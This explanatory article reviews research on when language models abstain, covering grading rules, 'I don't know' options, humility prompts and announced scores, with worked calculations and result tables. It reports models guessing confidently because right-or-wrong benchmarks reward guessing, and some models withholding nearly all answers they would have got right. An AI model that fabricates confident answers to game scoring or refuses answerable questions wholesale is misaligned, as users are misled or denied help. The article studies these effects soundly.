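# How "don't know" options, humility wording and fifty-fifty anchors change when language models abstain

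## What counts as abstaining, and when it pays

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. A model nearly always replies to a question, but the reply may be "I don't know" instead of an answer. Researchers call such a reply an abstention, and they study it because the usual alternative is a hallucination, a plausible and confident falsehood. How often a model abstains depends on what it has learned and, sometimes heavily, on the wording of the prompt, the text that the model receives. The person writing the prompt can list "Unknown" among the possible answers, give the model permission to say "I don't know", ask for humility, or ask for a probability, which lets the model reply with 50%.

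Suppose a model doesn't know whether Canberra lies farther south than Cape Town. (It does, by a little over one degree.) If the prompt tells it to reply yes or no, it must either guess or disobey the instruction. If "Unknown" is also an option, the model can choose it, but that reply hides any leaning towards yes or no. If the prompt lists no options and says "say so if you are unsure", the model can reply in any wording, such as "I'm not sure", "yes" or "probably yes, but check a map". If the prompt asks for the probability that Canberra lies farther south, the reply is a number, whose format doesn't mark it as a non-answer. The same patchy knowledge can therefore produce a guess, an "Unknown", a hedged yes or a figure of 60%, and only some of these will be counted as abstentions.

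### Replies that are not answers

A model abstains when it withholds an answer to the question asked. It refuses when it declines the request itself, for policy or other reasons. For example, a chatbot may refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent even if it could do so correctly. A hedged answer commits to a position but softens it, as "probably yes" does. A midpoint answer is a forecast of 50% on a yes/no question, which may be the model's actual estimate or a way to avoid giving one.

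The literature does not follow these distinctions consistently, so two papers that each report an abstention rate of 30% may be describing rather different behaviour. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Know Your Limits*, define abstention as refusal to answer and include refusals on grounds of harm. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) uses "refusal" only for requests that a system declines in order to maintain safety and ethical standards. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, exclude policy and safety refusals. They count a response as an abstention if it refrains from answering directly, which can include giving caveats or answering only part of the question. "Probably yes, but check a map" could count as an abstention under their definition and as an answer in a study that looks only for a yes or a no. They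 used a small language model to classify responses, and it was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample.

Some replies both abstain and answer. Wen and colleagues give the example "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...", and they represent such partial abstention as a value between 0 (the model answers) and 1 (it abstains fully). Most automatic scoring ignores the values in between. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) has a workable rule for doubtful cases. It codes a reply by whether the model carried out the request, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer anyway, or agree to answer and then don't. Apologies, hedges and explanations don't affect the coding, so "I can't be certain, but yes" counts as an answer.

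### Three reasons for not answering

Sometimes a question has a known answer that the model lacks. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, to be given as day and month "if you know". Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. The model guessed each time, even though the prompt allowed it to abstain.

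Other questions have no definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues imagine an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't say how much the dog weighs. More medical knowledge would not help, so a useful reply would be to ask for the weight.

Some questions are unknowable in the strict sense, such as whether a fair coin will land heads at noon tomorrow, because no one can yet predict the result better than chance. A question about an election held after the model's training data ended is different, because many people know the result. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), a taxonomy of refusals, likewise separates events that postdate the training data from answers that are generally unknown.

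These reasons call for different tests. A model forced to answer the birthday question will be right or wrong, but no figure it gives for the dog's dose can be right. A model forced to choose heads or tails will be right half the time by luck. If the prompt asks for a probability instead, 50% is a complete answer rather than an abstention.

### The rule for abstaining

Whether a model should abstain when it might be wrong depends on how bad an error would be. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer 0, and an abstention t, where t is between 0 and 1. Let p be the probability that the model's best answer is correct. Answering then scores p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p on average, while abstaining always scores t. So the model should answer when p is greater than t and abstain when p is less than t. When p = t, both choices have the same average score.

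Some examinations, among them the Indian JEE and older versions of the American SAT, take points away for errors instead. The two schemes are one scheme in different units. Subtract t from each of the three scores and divide by 1 − t: a correct answer still earns 1, an abstention now earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t). Answering beats abstaining on this scale when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0.

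Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The term −pt appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves p > t, as before.

With t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right expects 0.8 from answering on the first scale, against 0.75 for abstaining; on the penalty scale it expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, against 0. It should answer. At 70% the comparison reads 0.7 against 0.75, or 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 against 0, and it should abstain. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues misprints this penalty as 2.)

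The same rule applies to other payoffs. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts that announce rewards for answering and abstaining. It mostly uses +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being correct then earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which exceeds 0.4 only when p is above 0.7.

No value of t suits every question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift, and they propose stating the scoring in the prompt. The rule also assumes a reliable value of p. A model that poorly estimates its chance of being correct can follow the rule exactly and still abstain on the wrong questions.

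### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". That sets t to 0, so any answer with some chance of being right beats abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove this by noting that, whatever the test-taker believes, at least one possible response has a positive probability of earning the point, while an abstention has none. Their preprint illustrates the result with two models. Model A signals uncertainty when it should and never hallucinates. Model B is similar but scores higher because it guesses whenever A would abstain.

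The pattern appears in real models. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, without telling the models how errors would be scored. The last column below applies a penalty of one point per error to their results.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions, no penalty | Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
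| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |

The older o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but it makes more than three times as many errors. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer reverses the order and puts both models below zero, so answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher than either. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports similar results from the company's own testing, with o4-mini 24% correct and 75% wrong, and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22% correct and 26% wrong.

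Of ten prominent benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gives little. Some benchmarks outside that group also give credit. BBQ, a test for social bias, includes a question about who planted a bomb when a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene, and its answer key lists a version of "I don't know" as correct. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, methods and finished models by benchmark scores, so the reward for guessing shapes how models behave. The SimpleQA figures fit this argument from incentives, but they cannot show how either model came to behave as it does.

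### Measuring abstention and confidence

Suppose a model is given 100 questions with known answers and abstains on 30. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 0.70. An experimenter can ask those 30 questions again with no option to abstain, to find out what lay behind the abstentions. The model's reply is called the forced answer. For example, "Unknown" on the Canberra question might become "yes". Zong and colleagues base their evaluation on this two-stage procedure, and combine the model's free and forced answers to see which questions it would get right.

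Suppose the model would get 60 of the 100 questions right and 40 wrong if it had to answer them all. Abstention targeting, written J, is the abstention rate on the questions it would get wrong minus the rate on those it would get right. If 24 of the 30 abstentions come from the 40 and 6 from the 60, then J = 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. If 12 come from the 40 and 18 from the 60, then J = 0.30 − 0.30 = 0, and the abstentions are no better targeted than random ones. Coverage is 0.70 in both cases. J runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the model abstains on every question it would get wrong and on no others. J is not meaningful for the dog's dose, where no forced answer is correct. On coin flips, J stays near zero even if the abstentions are sensible.

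When a model replies with a probability, it can be scored on calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often things turn out true. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency across groups of forecasts with similar probabilities, weighted by group size. If six of ten events forecast at 80% happen, and three of ten forecast at 30%, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the error is 0.1.

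The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The Brier score can be above zero even when calibration error is zero. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning has no calibration error but a Brier score of 0.21, while a forecaster who always knew whether it would rain would score 0. Calibration error also does not detect hallucination. Kalai and colleagues note that a model has a calibration error of zero if all its answers are wrong and it gives each one 0% confidence.

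### What a higher abstention rate leaves open

Here, a model is honest about its uncertainty if it abstains where its answers would probably be wrong and answers where they would probably be right. The abstention rate alone doesn't show whether it does this. Zong and colleagues told Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, to say "I don't know" when uncertain, and tested it on PopQA, a set of factual questions weighted towards obscure subjects. Coverage fell to 0.002, and the error rate among the answers it still gave fell from 68% under a plain prompt to 12%. That lower error rate is misleading on its own, because the model also withheld 99.4% of the answers it would have got right, leaving J at 0.006.

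The abstention rate can also change a lot without any change to the model. In a second SimpleQA run, Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that errors carried no penalty and that it should not abstain. Its non-answers dropped from 63.2% to 1.5%. Correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and wrong ones by 55.9, which suggests that the model had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong. It would be odd to call GPT-5-mini less honest in the second run when only its instructions had changed, and the same caution applies when a prompt raises the abstention rate.

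Training also makes abstention harder to interpret. After the initial training on large amounts of text, developers use instruction tuning, which trains the model on example requests paired with suitable responses, so that it follows instructions rather than merely continuing the text. Wen and colleagues report that including examples of abstention at this stage makes models better at abstaining but can also make them abstain too much. A model may learn to say "I don't know" from such examples without learning to judge when it should. This is plausible because Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, took true/false questions on which models had chosen "Unknown" and found that the models answered about 66% of them correctly once that option was removed, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

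## What the non-answer option is taken to mean

A list of answers can include a non-answer option, a choice such as "Unknown" that lets the model reply without picking an answer. The usual wordings of this option mean different things. "I don't know" describes the speaker, "none of the above" describes the list of choices, and "cannot be determined" describes the question or the information that comes with it. "I need assistance" is a request, so it is neither true nor false.

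Suppose a model that knows no geography gets the Canberra question with "yes" and "no" as choices. It could truthfully pick "I don't know", but "none of the above" would be false because one of the two answers is right, and "cannot be determined" would be false because an atlas shows which. In the question about the dog's prednisone, if the choices were 25 mg, 50 mg and 75 mg and nobody had weighed the dog, "cannot be determined" would be correct, and a vet could choose it with full confidence. A model that reads the three non-answer options literally should therefore choose them at different rates, whereas a model that treats them all as ways to avoid answering should not.

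### Three wordings on medical questions

In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared three wordings of the non-answer option on multiple-choice medical questions. The questions came from MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams; MedQA, which has patient cases in the style of the American licensing exam; and the journal JAMA's Clinical Challenges, which are difficult real cases. They replaced the correct answer to each question with "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". In the main comparison, three wrong answers remained, so a model choosing at random would pick the replacement 25% of the time, and any other choice was an error. They tested seventeen models, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Each model answered once directly and once after writing out its reasoning step by step.

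On all three sets, the models chose "None of the Above" most often on average, followed by "I don't know" and then "I need assistance". The differences could be large. On the JAMA cases, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" 51% of the time, "I don't know" 25% and "I need assistance" 20%, giving error rates of 49%, 75% and 80%. Even with only one wrong answer left, when random choice would have selected "I need assistance" 50% of the time, the models chose it just 36% of the time on average.

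Step-by-step reasoning raised the average rate at which models chose "None of the Above" by 8.5 percentage points on MedMCQA, 4.0 on MedQA and 2.4 on JAMA. It also raised the rates for the other two wordings, though often only from below chance to chance level, and the gaps between the wordings remained. For some models, reasoning lowered the rate. Llama-3.1 8B chose "None of the Above" on 78% of the MedQA questions when it answered directly and on 53% when it reasoned first.

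In a further experiment, Guo and colleagues offered both "I don't know" and "None of the Above". The prompt told the models to choose "None of the Above" if they could confidently rule out every listed answer, and "I don't know" if they weren't certain enough to make a diagnosis. The table shows averages over the 17 models when the list had three wrong answers. All choices other than the wrong answers and "I don't know" were "None of the Above".

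| Question set | Wrong answers, "None of the Above" only | The same, with step-by-step reasoning | Wrong answers, "I don't know" added | Chose "I don't know" when added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 68% | 59% | 63% | 8% |
| MedQA | 62% | 58% | 52% | 9% |
| JAMA | 74% | 72% | 71% | 5% |

According to the paper's abstract, merely including "I don't know" increases the number of wrong answers. On average, however, wrong answers fell on all three sets, by about 5, 10 and 3 points. Part of that fall may be mechanical, since a model choosing at random would be wrong 75% of the time with four options and 60% with "I don't know" as a fifth. Wrong answers did increase for particular models in particular conditions. When GPT-5.2 answered directly, the extra option raised its errors by 3 points on JAMA and lowered them by 2 on MedQA; when it reasoned first, errors fell by 6 on JAMA and rose by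 7 on MedQA. It chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases. Only four of the 17 models showed the expected shift of some wrong answers or rejections to "I don't know".

Guo and colleagues interpret their results as a sign of an active aversion to abstaining, which they attribute to training on human feedback. They define a "humility deficit" as a model's accuracy when the right answer is present minus its rate of choosing "None of the Above" when it is absent, and they report that the deficit generally grows with model size. This measure can mislead because it also grows when accuracy improves. The rate of "None of the Above" on JAMA rose from 7% to 20% between the smallest and largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, yet the deficit widened from 23 to 39 points because accuracy rose more. The Llama 3.1 models fit the interpretation better, since the rate fell from 43% to 32% between the 8B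 and 70B versions. The paper also describes GPT-5.2 as having the lowest abstention rate of all the models, but its results for "None of the Above" contradict this, since GPT-5.2 had the highest rate on JAMA and one of the highest on the other two sets.

Because the experiment removes the right answer, "None of the Above" becomes correct, and a model that chooses it hasn't really abstained. J can't be calculated either, because every forced answer would be wrong. A wording that leads models to choose "None of the Above" often here might therefore do so just as often when the right answer is on the list.

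### How far literal meaning explains the gap

Part of the gap between the three medical wordings may come from what they literally mean, because "None of the Above" gives a verdict on the choices, while the other two make a statement about the model or ask for help. The medical questions always had an incomplete list, and the prompt told models to choose "None of the Above" once they had ruled out the other choices. The system prompts, the standing instructions that precede the question, also differed between tasks, so both they and the label may explain some of the difference.

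Literal meaning can't explain all of the difference, though. A doctor who is sure that three diagnoses are wrong would prefer "None of the Above" to "I don't know" because it is more informative, but would still choose "I don't know" over a diagnosis already ruled out. GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" on 51% of the JAMA cases but "I don't know" on only 25% of the same cases, so on roughly a quarter of them it picked a wrong answer although it would have rejected the whole list under the other wording. It may have treated "I don't know" as a poor exam answer, but we can't tell from its choices alone why it avoided the option.

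An experiment could separate the explanations by testing all the wordings on the same questions with identical instructions, once with the right answer among the options and once without it. If only the literal meaning mattered, "None of the Above" would lose its advantage when the right answer was listed.

### Wrong answers and questions without answers

A model that chooses "Unknown" may lack a fact, as with Adam Kalai's birthday, or it may have noticed that the question has no answer, as with the dog's dose. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested whether the same signal in a model reveals both. He gave five open models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, answerable and unanswerable questions from SelfAware, a benchmark designed for this distinction. Most models got 150 questions of each kind. He then sorted the questions into those the model answered correctly, those it answered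 wrongly, and those it should not have answered.

He trained simple classifiers on two kinds of signal. The first was output confidence, which reflects the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. The second was the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it finishes reading the question, before it writes anything. Each score below is the probability that a classifier ranks a random pair of questions, one from each group, in the right order; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

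| Signal | Right answers against wrong ones | Answerable questions against unanswerable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.64 to 0.84 | 0.54 to 0.67 |
| Hidden states | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.97 to 0.99 |

Output confidence predicts fairly well whether an answer is right, but poorly whether the question has an answer. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, on a standardised scale, confidence averaged 0.77 for correct answers, −0.23 for wrong answers and −0.05 for unanswerable questions. A rule that abstains below some level of confidence would therefore treat wrong answers and unanswerable questions almost alike. The hidden states can also be used to predict correctness, particularly in the larger models, so the information they provide partly overlaps with output confidence. The scores for correctness are less certain, because the models answered only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions correctly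 and the test sets were small.

The near-perfect scores for answerability should be heavily discounted. Wagner found that a classifier given only the words of the question, with no information from the model, reached 0.87, because the unanswerable questions in SelfAware differ from the rest in subject and vocabulary. He therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a collection of real questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", some of which assume something false. The word-based classifier scored only 0.59 there. Trained classifiers scored 0.69 to 0.73 on hidden states and 0.50 to 0.58 on output confidence, so the hidden states still carried a signal, though a much weaker one, while output confidence was close to useless.

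Asking models directly whether a question's premise was sound helped only a little on CREPE. Four models' replies scored 0.64 to 0.67, while Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.43, below chance, because it approved nearly every question. Instructing a model to check premises before answering led it to dispute sound and false premises alike, with 57% false challenges. Applying the same instruction only where a classifier on the hidden states flagged a likely false premise tripled the precision of the challenges.

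A single "Unknown" option is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose a test has 50 answerable and 50 unanswerable questions, and a model chooses "Unknown" 40 times. If all 40 are on unanswerable questions, the model detects most of those but still guesses when it lacks a fact. If they are all on answerable questions, it abstains when it lacks a fact but makes up answers to the unanswerable ones. The abstention rate is 40% in both cases. A prompt that raises it to 50% could have affected the model's ability to detect unanswerable questions, its ability to recognize gaps in its knowledge, or neither. An experimenter who knows which questions are answerable can report a separate abstention rate for each kind.

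Offering two separate options, such as "I don't know" and "cannot be determined", may not help much, because the models in the medical results rarely used "I don't know" when a more assertive alternative was also offered. Wagner separates the two judgements outside the prompt, with one threshold for answerability and another for correctness. He set limits of 15% on answers to unanswerable questions and 50% on wrong answers. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the two thresholds met both limits while retaining 75% of the correct answers, compared with 31% for a single confidence threshold. The method requires access to the model's hidden states, which companies don't usually provide for their commercial models.

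### What people do with a "don't know" option

Survey researchers have argued for decades over whether to offer people a "don't know" option. Pollsters usually leave it off the list and record it only when a respondent volunteers it. A "no opinion" filter instead invites people to say they have no view, through either a preliminary question or a listed choice. In 1979 Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found many "floaters", people who say "don't know" when they have that option, but described the understanding of this group as "rudimentary".

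One explanation is that floaters have no opinion and feel pressed to make one up when the option is missing. Another is that they have an opinion, or could form one, but choose the option to avoid the effort, which is known as satisficing. Krosnick and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, examined nine experiments from three household surveys and found that the least educated respondents were the most likely to choose the option. They concluded that it encourages satisficing and shrinks the usable sample without improving the remaining answers. Many survey organisations followed their advice to leave the option out.

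Less educated people choose the option more often, but both explanations predict this, since these respondents may know less about the issue or find the question more work. A better test is to remove the option and see how the answers change. If floaters have no opinions, their forced answers should be close to random and pull the overall result towards an even split. If they were only saving effort, the balance of opinion should stay about the same.

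Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, ran such a test online with 4,810 American adults and eight policy questions. Half of the participants could choose "don't know", and the other half could only skip a question. Those offered "don't know" gave no answer 15% of the time, compared with 0.05% (10 times in 19,240) for those who could only skip. On the estate tax 38.5% chose "don't know", and on capital gains tax 20% did, while the other questions drew roughly 6% to 13%. The option raised non-answers by more than 20 percentage points among people who knew little about politics and by about 10 among those who knew a lot.

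The estate tax question gives the clearest evidence of empty answers. Without a "don't know" option, poorly informed respondents split almost evenly over whether to keep the tax. When the option was offered, only 39% of those who still gave an opinion wanted to keep it. One participant, asked again without the option, complained, "I did not change from not knowing to knowing the answer". But across all eight questions and all respondents, the option moved the balance of opinion by only about 1 point, which could be chance, and well-informed people's answers barely moved on most topics. Elkjær and Wlezien conclude that both explanations are partly right, because the option mainly removes empty answers where people know little and mainly invites satisficing where an issue is familiar.

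Their comparison resembles the forced-answer test for models, except that an opinion has no answer key and so no J. The 66% accuracy that Ling and colleagues found after removing "Unknown" is similarly mixed, better than guessing but far from full knowledge. The idea of saved effort applies less well to models. A model that replies with a single letter does the same amount of computation whichever letter it picks, so if it chooses "Unknown" despite having a usable answer, there must be another reason, such as its training or the prompt.

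*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) directly tested whether adding a "don't know" option shifts models' answers as it shifts people's. People without a view tend to split between the middle option and "don't know" when they can choose either, so adding "don't know" should reduce support for the middle option. The study added it to 126 American opinion questions with graded answers, such as "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose", and collected 50 replies to each version from each of nine models, all now old.

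When "don't know" was available, five of the nine models chose the middle option less often, as people do, but only by 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points. Three showed no significant change, and GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the middle option about 12 points more often. Typing errors, which hardly affect people's answers, also shifted several models' answers. Llama 2 13B's answers shifted by 4.1 points when the researchers added "don't know" and by 3.6 to 5.8 points when they garbled the spelling, so its apparent similarity to people may only reflect a general sensitivity to prompt changes.

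The same study also compared versions of a question with and without the middle option. When it is missing, people move to the milder answers on either side. Six of the nine models did the same, by 12 to 26 points, so the middle option affected them much more than adding "don't know" did. The shift was larger in the chat versions of Llama 2, which were further trained on instructions and human feedback, than in the base versions.

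Tjuatja and colleagues measured only how often models chose the middle option, not how often they chose "don't know". They also repeated each request until the model returned one of the listed letters, which discarded any abstention or refusal in the model's own words. They had planned to include GPT-4 but left it out because it so rarely gave a valid reply.

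## Permission to say "I don't know" and requests for humility

Prompts meant to make a model more cautious often combine three different instructions: permission to abstain ("If you truly don't know, first say 'I don't know.'"), a warning that errors are harmful ("Any wrong answer that you generate can have extreme negative impacts"), and a request for a humble attitude ("Treat all topics with respect and humility."). The permission and humility lines come from the prompts of Zong and colleagues. The warning comes from *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026), which tested models on pictures and documents.

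Suppose a model is 65% sure that Canberra lies farther south than Cape Town. If the prompt only permits it to abstain, the model has to choose its own threshold t for how sure it must be to answer. A warning about errors raises t, perhaps above 0.65, in which case the model would abstain. A request for humility mentions neither abstaining nor a penalty for errors, so the model might lower its estimate, abstain, or reply "probably yes". With all three instructions, the model has to write the abstention itself rather than pick a listed "Unknown" option.

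### Permission on its own

Zong and colleagues tested permission by itself to compare it with I-CALM, their longer prompt. They asked three models the 14,267 PopQA questions, once with no further instructions and once with the permission sentence.

| Model | Coverage, plain prompt | Coverage, with permission | Wrong among answers, plain prompt | Wrong among answers, with permission | J, with permission |
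|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.97 | 0.290 | 53% | 22% | 0.345 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.999 | 0.704 | 44% | 33% | 0.306 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.963 | 0.002 | 68% | 12% | 0.006 |

The same sentence made Gemini abstain on about 30% of the questions, GPT-5 mini on 71% and Llama on nearly all of them. Gemini and GPT-5 mini have similar values of J, but GPT-5 mini withheld 88% of the answers it would have got wrong and 53% of those it would have got right, compared with 47% and 16% for Gemini. Which is preferable depends on how serious an error is, which the permission sentence doesn't specify.

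The prompt also told the models to follow any "I don't know" with their best guess in the same reply. Zong and colleagues treat this guess as the forced answer, so the two stages of their evaluation are parts of one response. Abstaining may therefore have less of a downside here than in an ordinary conversation, because the user gets an answer anyway. The guess may also be worse because it comes right after the model has said it doesn't know. Either effect could change J, and Zong and colleagues don't measure them.

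### What I-CALM adds

I-CALM keeps the permission sentence and also asks for a confidence figure between 0 and 1 with each answer. It states a score of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". These scores appear only in the prompt and aren't used to train the model. A system prompt also tells the model to be truthful, show respect and humility on every topic, assume nothing that the evidence doesn't support, take responsibility for the effects of what it says, and value reason and clarity.

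The design follows three questions a person might ask before speaking: whether they know enough, what happens if they are wrong, and whether they are entitled to present the claim as fact. The third draws on the philosopher Timothy Williamson's argument that people should assert only what they know.

On PopQA with the full prompt, GPT-5 mini had a coverage of 0.564 and a J of 0.444. Gemini had a coverage of 0.706 and a J of 0.380, and Llama had a coverage of 0.447 and a J of 0.490. All three J values were higher than with permission alone, and Llama no longer abstained on every question.

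Zong and colleagues also compared I-CALM with a harder baseline, in which the experimenter decides which answers to keep. They asked for confidence figures without the points or principles, ranked the answers by confidence, and kept just enough of the top ones to match I-CALM's coverage. This gave a J of 0.482 for GPT-5 mini, 0.328 for Gemini and 0.275 for Llama. I-CALM's J was 8% lower on GPT-5 mini, 16% higher on Gemini and 78% higher on Llama. The paper reports the average of these changes, a gain of 28.7%, but most of it comes from Llama.

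Zong and colleagues tested what each part contributes by removing the parts one at a time for GPT-5 mini. (The paper's list of models gives this model's identifier as "openai/gpt-5.5", so it isn't certain which model produced the figures.) Removing the principles raised coverage from 0.564 to 0.689 and lowered J from 0.444 to 0.381. Removing the points raised coverage to 0.76 and lowered J to 0.33. Removing the request for a confidence figure lowered both, coverage to 0.25 and J to 0.30.

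Asking for a confidence figure has a surprisingly large effect. One of the paper's intermediate prompts combines the permission sentence with a confidence figure and the +1 and −1 points, but offers no points for abstaining. Coverage under that prompt was 0.848 for GPT-5 mini, 0.850 for Gemini and 0.931 for Llama, which had answered almost nothing with permission alone. The points may explain part of the difference, but the removal test on GPT-5 mini suggests that the confidence figure matters a great deal. Zong and colleagues think it helps the model to assess itself and so prevents excessive abstention. A simpler possibility is that it gives the model another way to express doubt, since the model can answer and write 0.3 beside the answer. In either case, abstention rates from prompts that ask for confidence are not comparable with rates from prompts that don't.

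### The humility line by itself

The full set of principles can't show what humility does, because humility is half of one principle out of five. An appendix to the paper tests each principle alone on GPT-5 mini, with the points and the confidence request still in place. It doesn't report coverage, but coverage can be worked out from the total score. If C is coverage and F is the share of given answers that are wrong, the average score per question is

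C(1 − 2F) + 0.4(1 − C).

With only the humility principle, the model scored 4,368.4 points on 14,267 questions, an average of 0.306 per question, and 37.9% of its answers were wrong. Solving for coverage (C) gives about 0.59, and the coverage figures for the other principles come from the same calculation.

| Principles in the prompt | Coverage | Wrong among answers given | Wrong among all answers, guesses included |
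|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 41.8% | 55.5% |
| Truth | 0.59 | 37.9% | 56.2% |
| Respect and humility | 0.59 | 37.9% | 56.5% |
| No assumptions without evidence | 0.56 | 36.5% | 61.4% |
| Responsibility | 0.63 | 39.5% | 57.5% |
| Reason and clarity | 0.60 | 38.3% | 56.2% |
| All five | 0.56 | 35.5% | 55.0% |

The humility line lowered coverage by almost ten percentage points. Out of every 100 questions, the model gave about three fewer right answers and six fewer wrong ones. Roughly two thirds of the withdrawn answers were therefore wrong and a third were right. If the model had withdrawn answers at random, only 42% would have been wrong, so the line removed wrong answers disproportionately.

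It is much less clear that humility was responsible. Telling the model to be truthful or to honour reason and clarity had practically the same effect. The margins of error are about one percentage point either way, too wide to distinguish the effects of these three lines. Removing the humility line from the full set raised the error rate from 35.5% to 37.2%, while removing the truth line raised it to 38.1%. Zong and colleagues argue that the principles have effects beyond those of adding any extra instruction, because different principles affect different measures. But their argument needs a comparison with a neutral system prompt of similar length, which they didn't test.

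The line also includes a request for respect, and it applies to "all topics" rather than to the limits of the model's own knowledge. A prompt such as "remember that your memory for obscure facts is unreliable" would test humility more directly, and might work better or worse.

The principle about assumptions shows how J can be misleading. Used alone, it produces a J of about 0.59, the highest of any version by this calculation, compared with 0.444 for all five principles together. Yet the answers the model chose to give were slightly worse than with all five. J is high mainly because about 94% of the guesses after "I don't know" were wrong, compared with 86% when the prompt had no principles. A model told not to make assumptions may guess badly or decline to guess when forced to answer, which makes its abstentions look better targeted.

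The principles as a set had larger effects on other models than on GPT-5 mini. When Zong and colleagues added them to the points and the confidence request, J rose from 0.224 to 0.380 for Gemini and from 0.238 to 0.490 for Llama. Llama withheld another 33 answers per 100 questions, of which about 27 were wrong. Nobody tested the principles separately on these models, so the share of the effect due to humility is unknown.

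The full set of principles can also make a model worse at choosing which answers to withhold. On SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the principles raised the share of wrong answers that GPT-4o mini withheld from 35% to 45%, but they also raised the share of right answers it withheld from 17% to 33%. As a result, J fell from 0.181 to 0.120.

### Points that the model doesn't add up

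Announced points imply an exact threshold, so they can show whether a model follows the rule for abstaining. With +1, −1 and +0.4, that threshold is 70%. If a wrong answer costs 100 points instead of one, the break-even point satisfies

p − 100(1 − p) = 0.4,

which gives 101p = 100.4, so p is about 0.994. The model should now answer only when it is at least 99.4% sure.

The table lists results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA. These prompts asked for confidence figures but left out the principles. (For the three extreme schemes, this is an inference from the paper's comparison row, which matches that version of the prompt.) The last two coverage figures are calculated from the reported error rates.

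| Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Should answer when p exceeds | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | no points mentioned | 50% | 0.848 |
| +1 | −1 | +0.2 | 60% | 0.688 |
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 0.689 |
| +1 | −1 | +0.6 | 80% | 0.682 |
| +1 | −1 | +0.8 | 90% | 0.648 |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 0.694 |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | about 0.75 |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never | about 0.43 |

Mentioning a reward for "I don't know" lowered coverage by 16 percentage points. Raising the reward from 0.2 to 0.6 hardly changed coverage, although it moved the break-even point from 60% to 80%. Similarly, with the reward at 0.4, raising the penalty from zero to one point lowered coverage from 0.764 to 0.689, but raising it from one point to 100 didn't lower coverage any further.

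A well-calibrated model that followed the 99.4% rule would get fewer than 1% of its answers wrong. GPT-5 mini got 42.5% wrong, for an average of about −29 points per question. Always replying "I don't know" would have earned +0.4. When abstaining earned 40 points, no answer could be worth giving, yet the model answered about 43% of the questions.

Even with the full I-CALM prompt, GPT-5 mini earned 4,823 points under the scheme of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, fewer than the 5,707 it would have earned by abstaining on all 14,267 questions. The prompt may still be useful, since a person who wants answers would hardly value "I don't know" at 0.4 on every question. But the result suggests that the model treats the announced points as a hint that abstaining is acceptable and doesn't compare its chance of being right with the threshold they imply.

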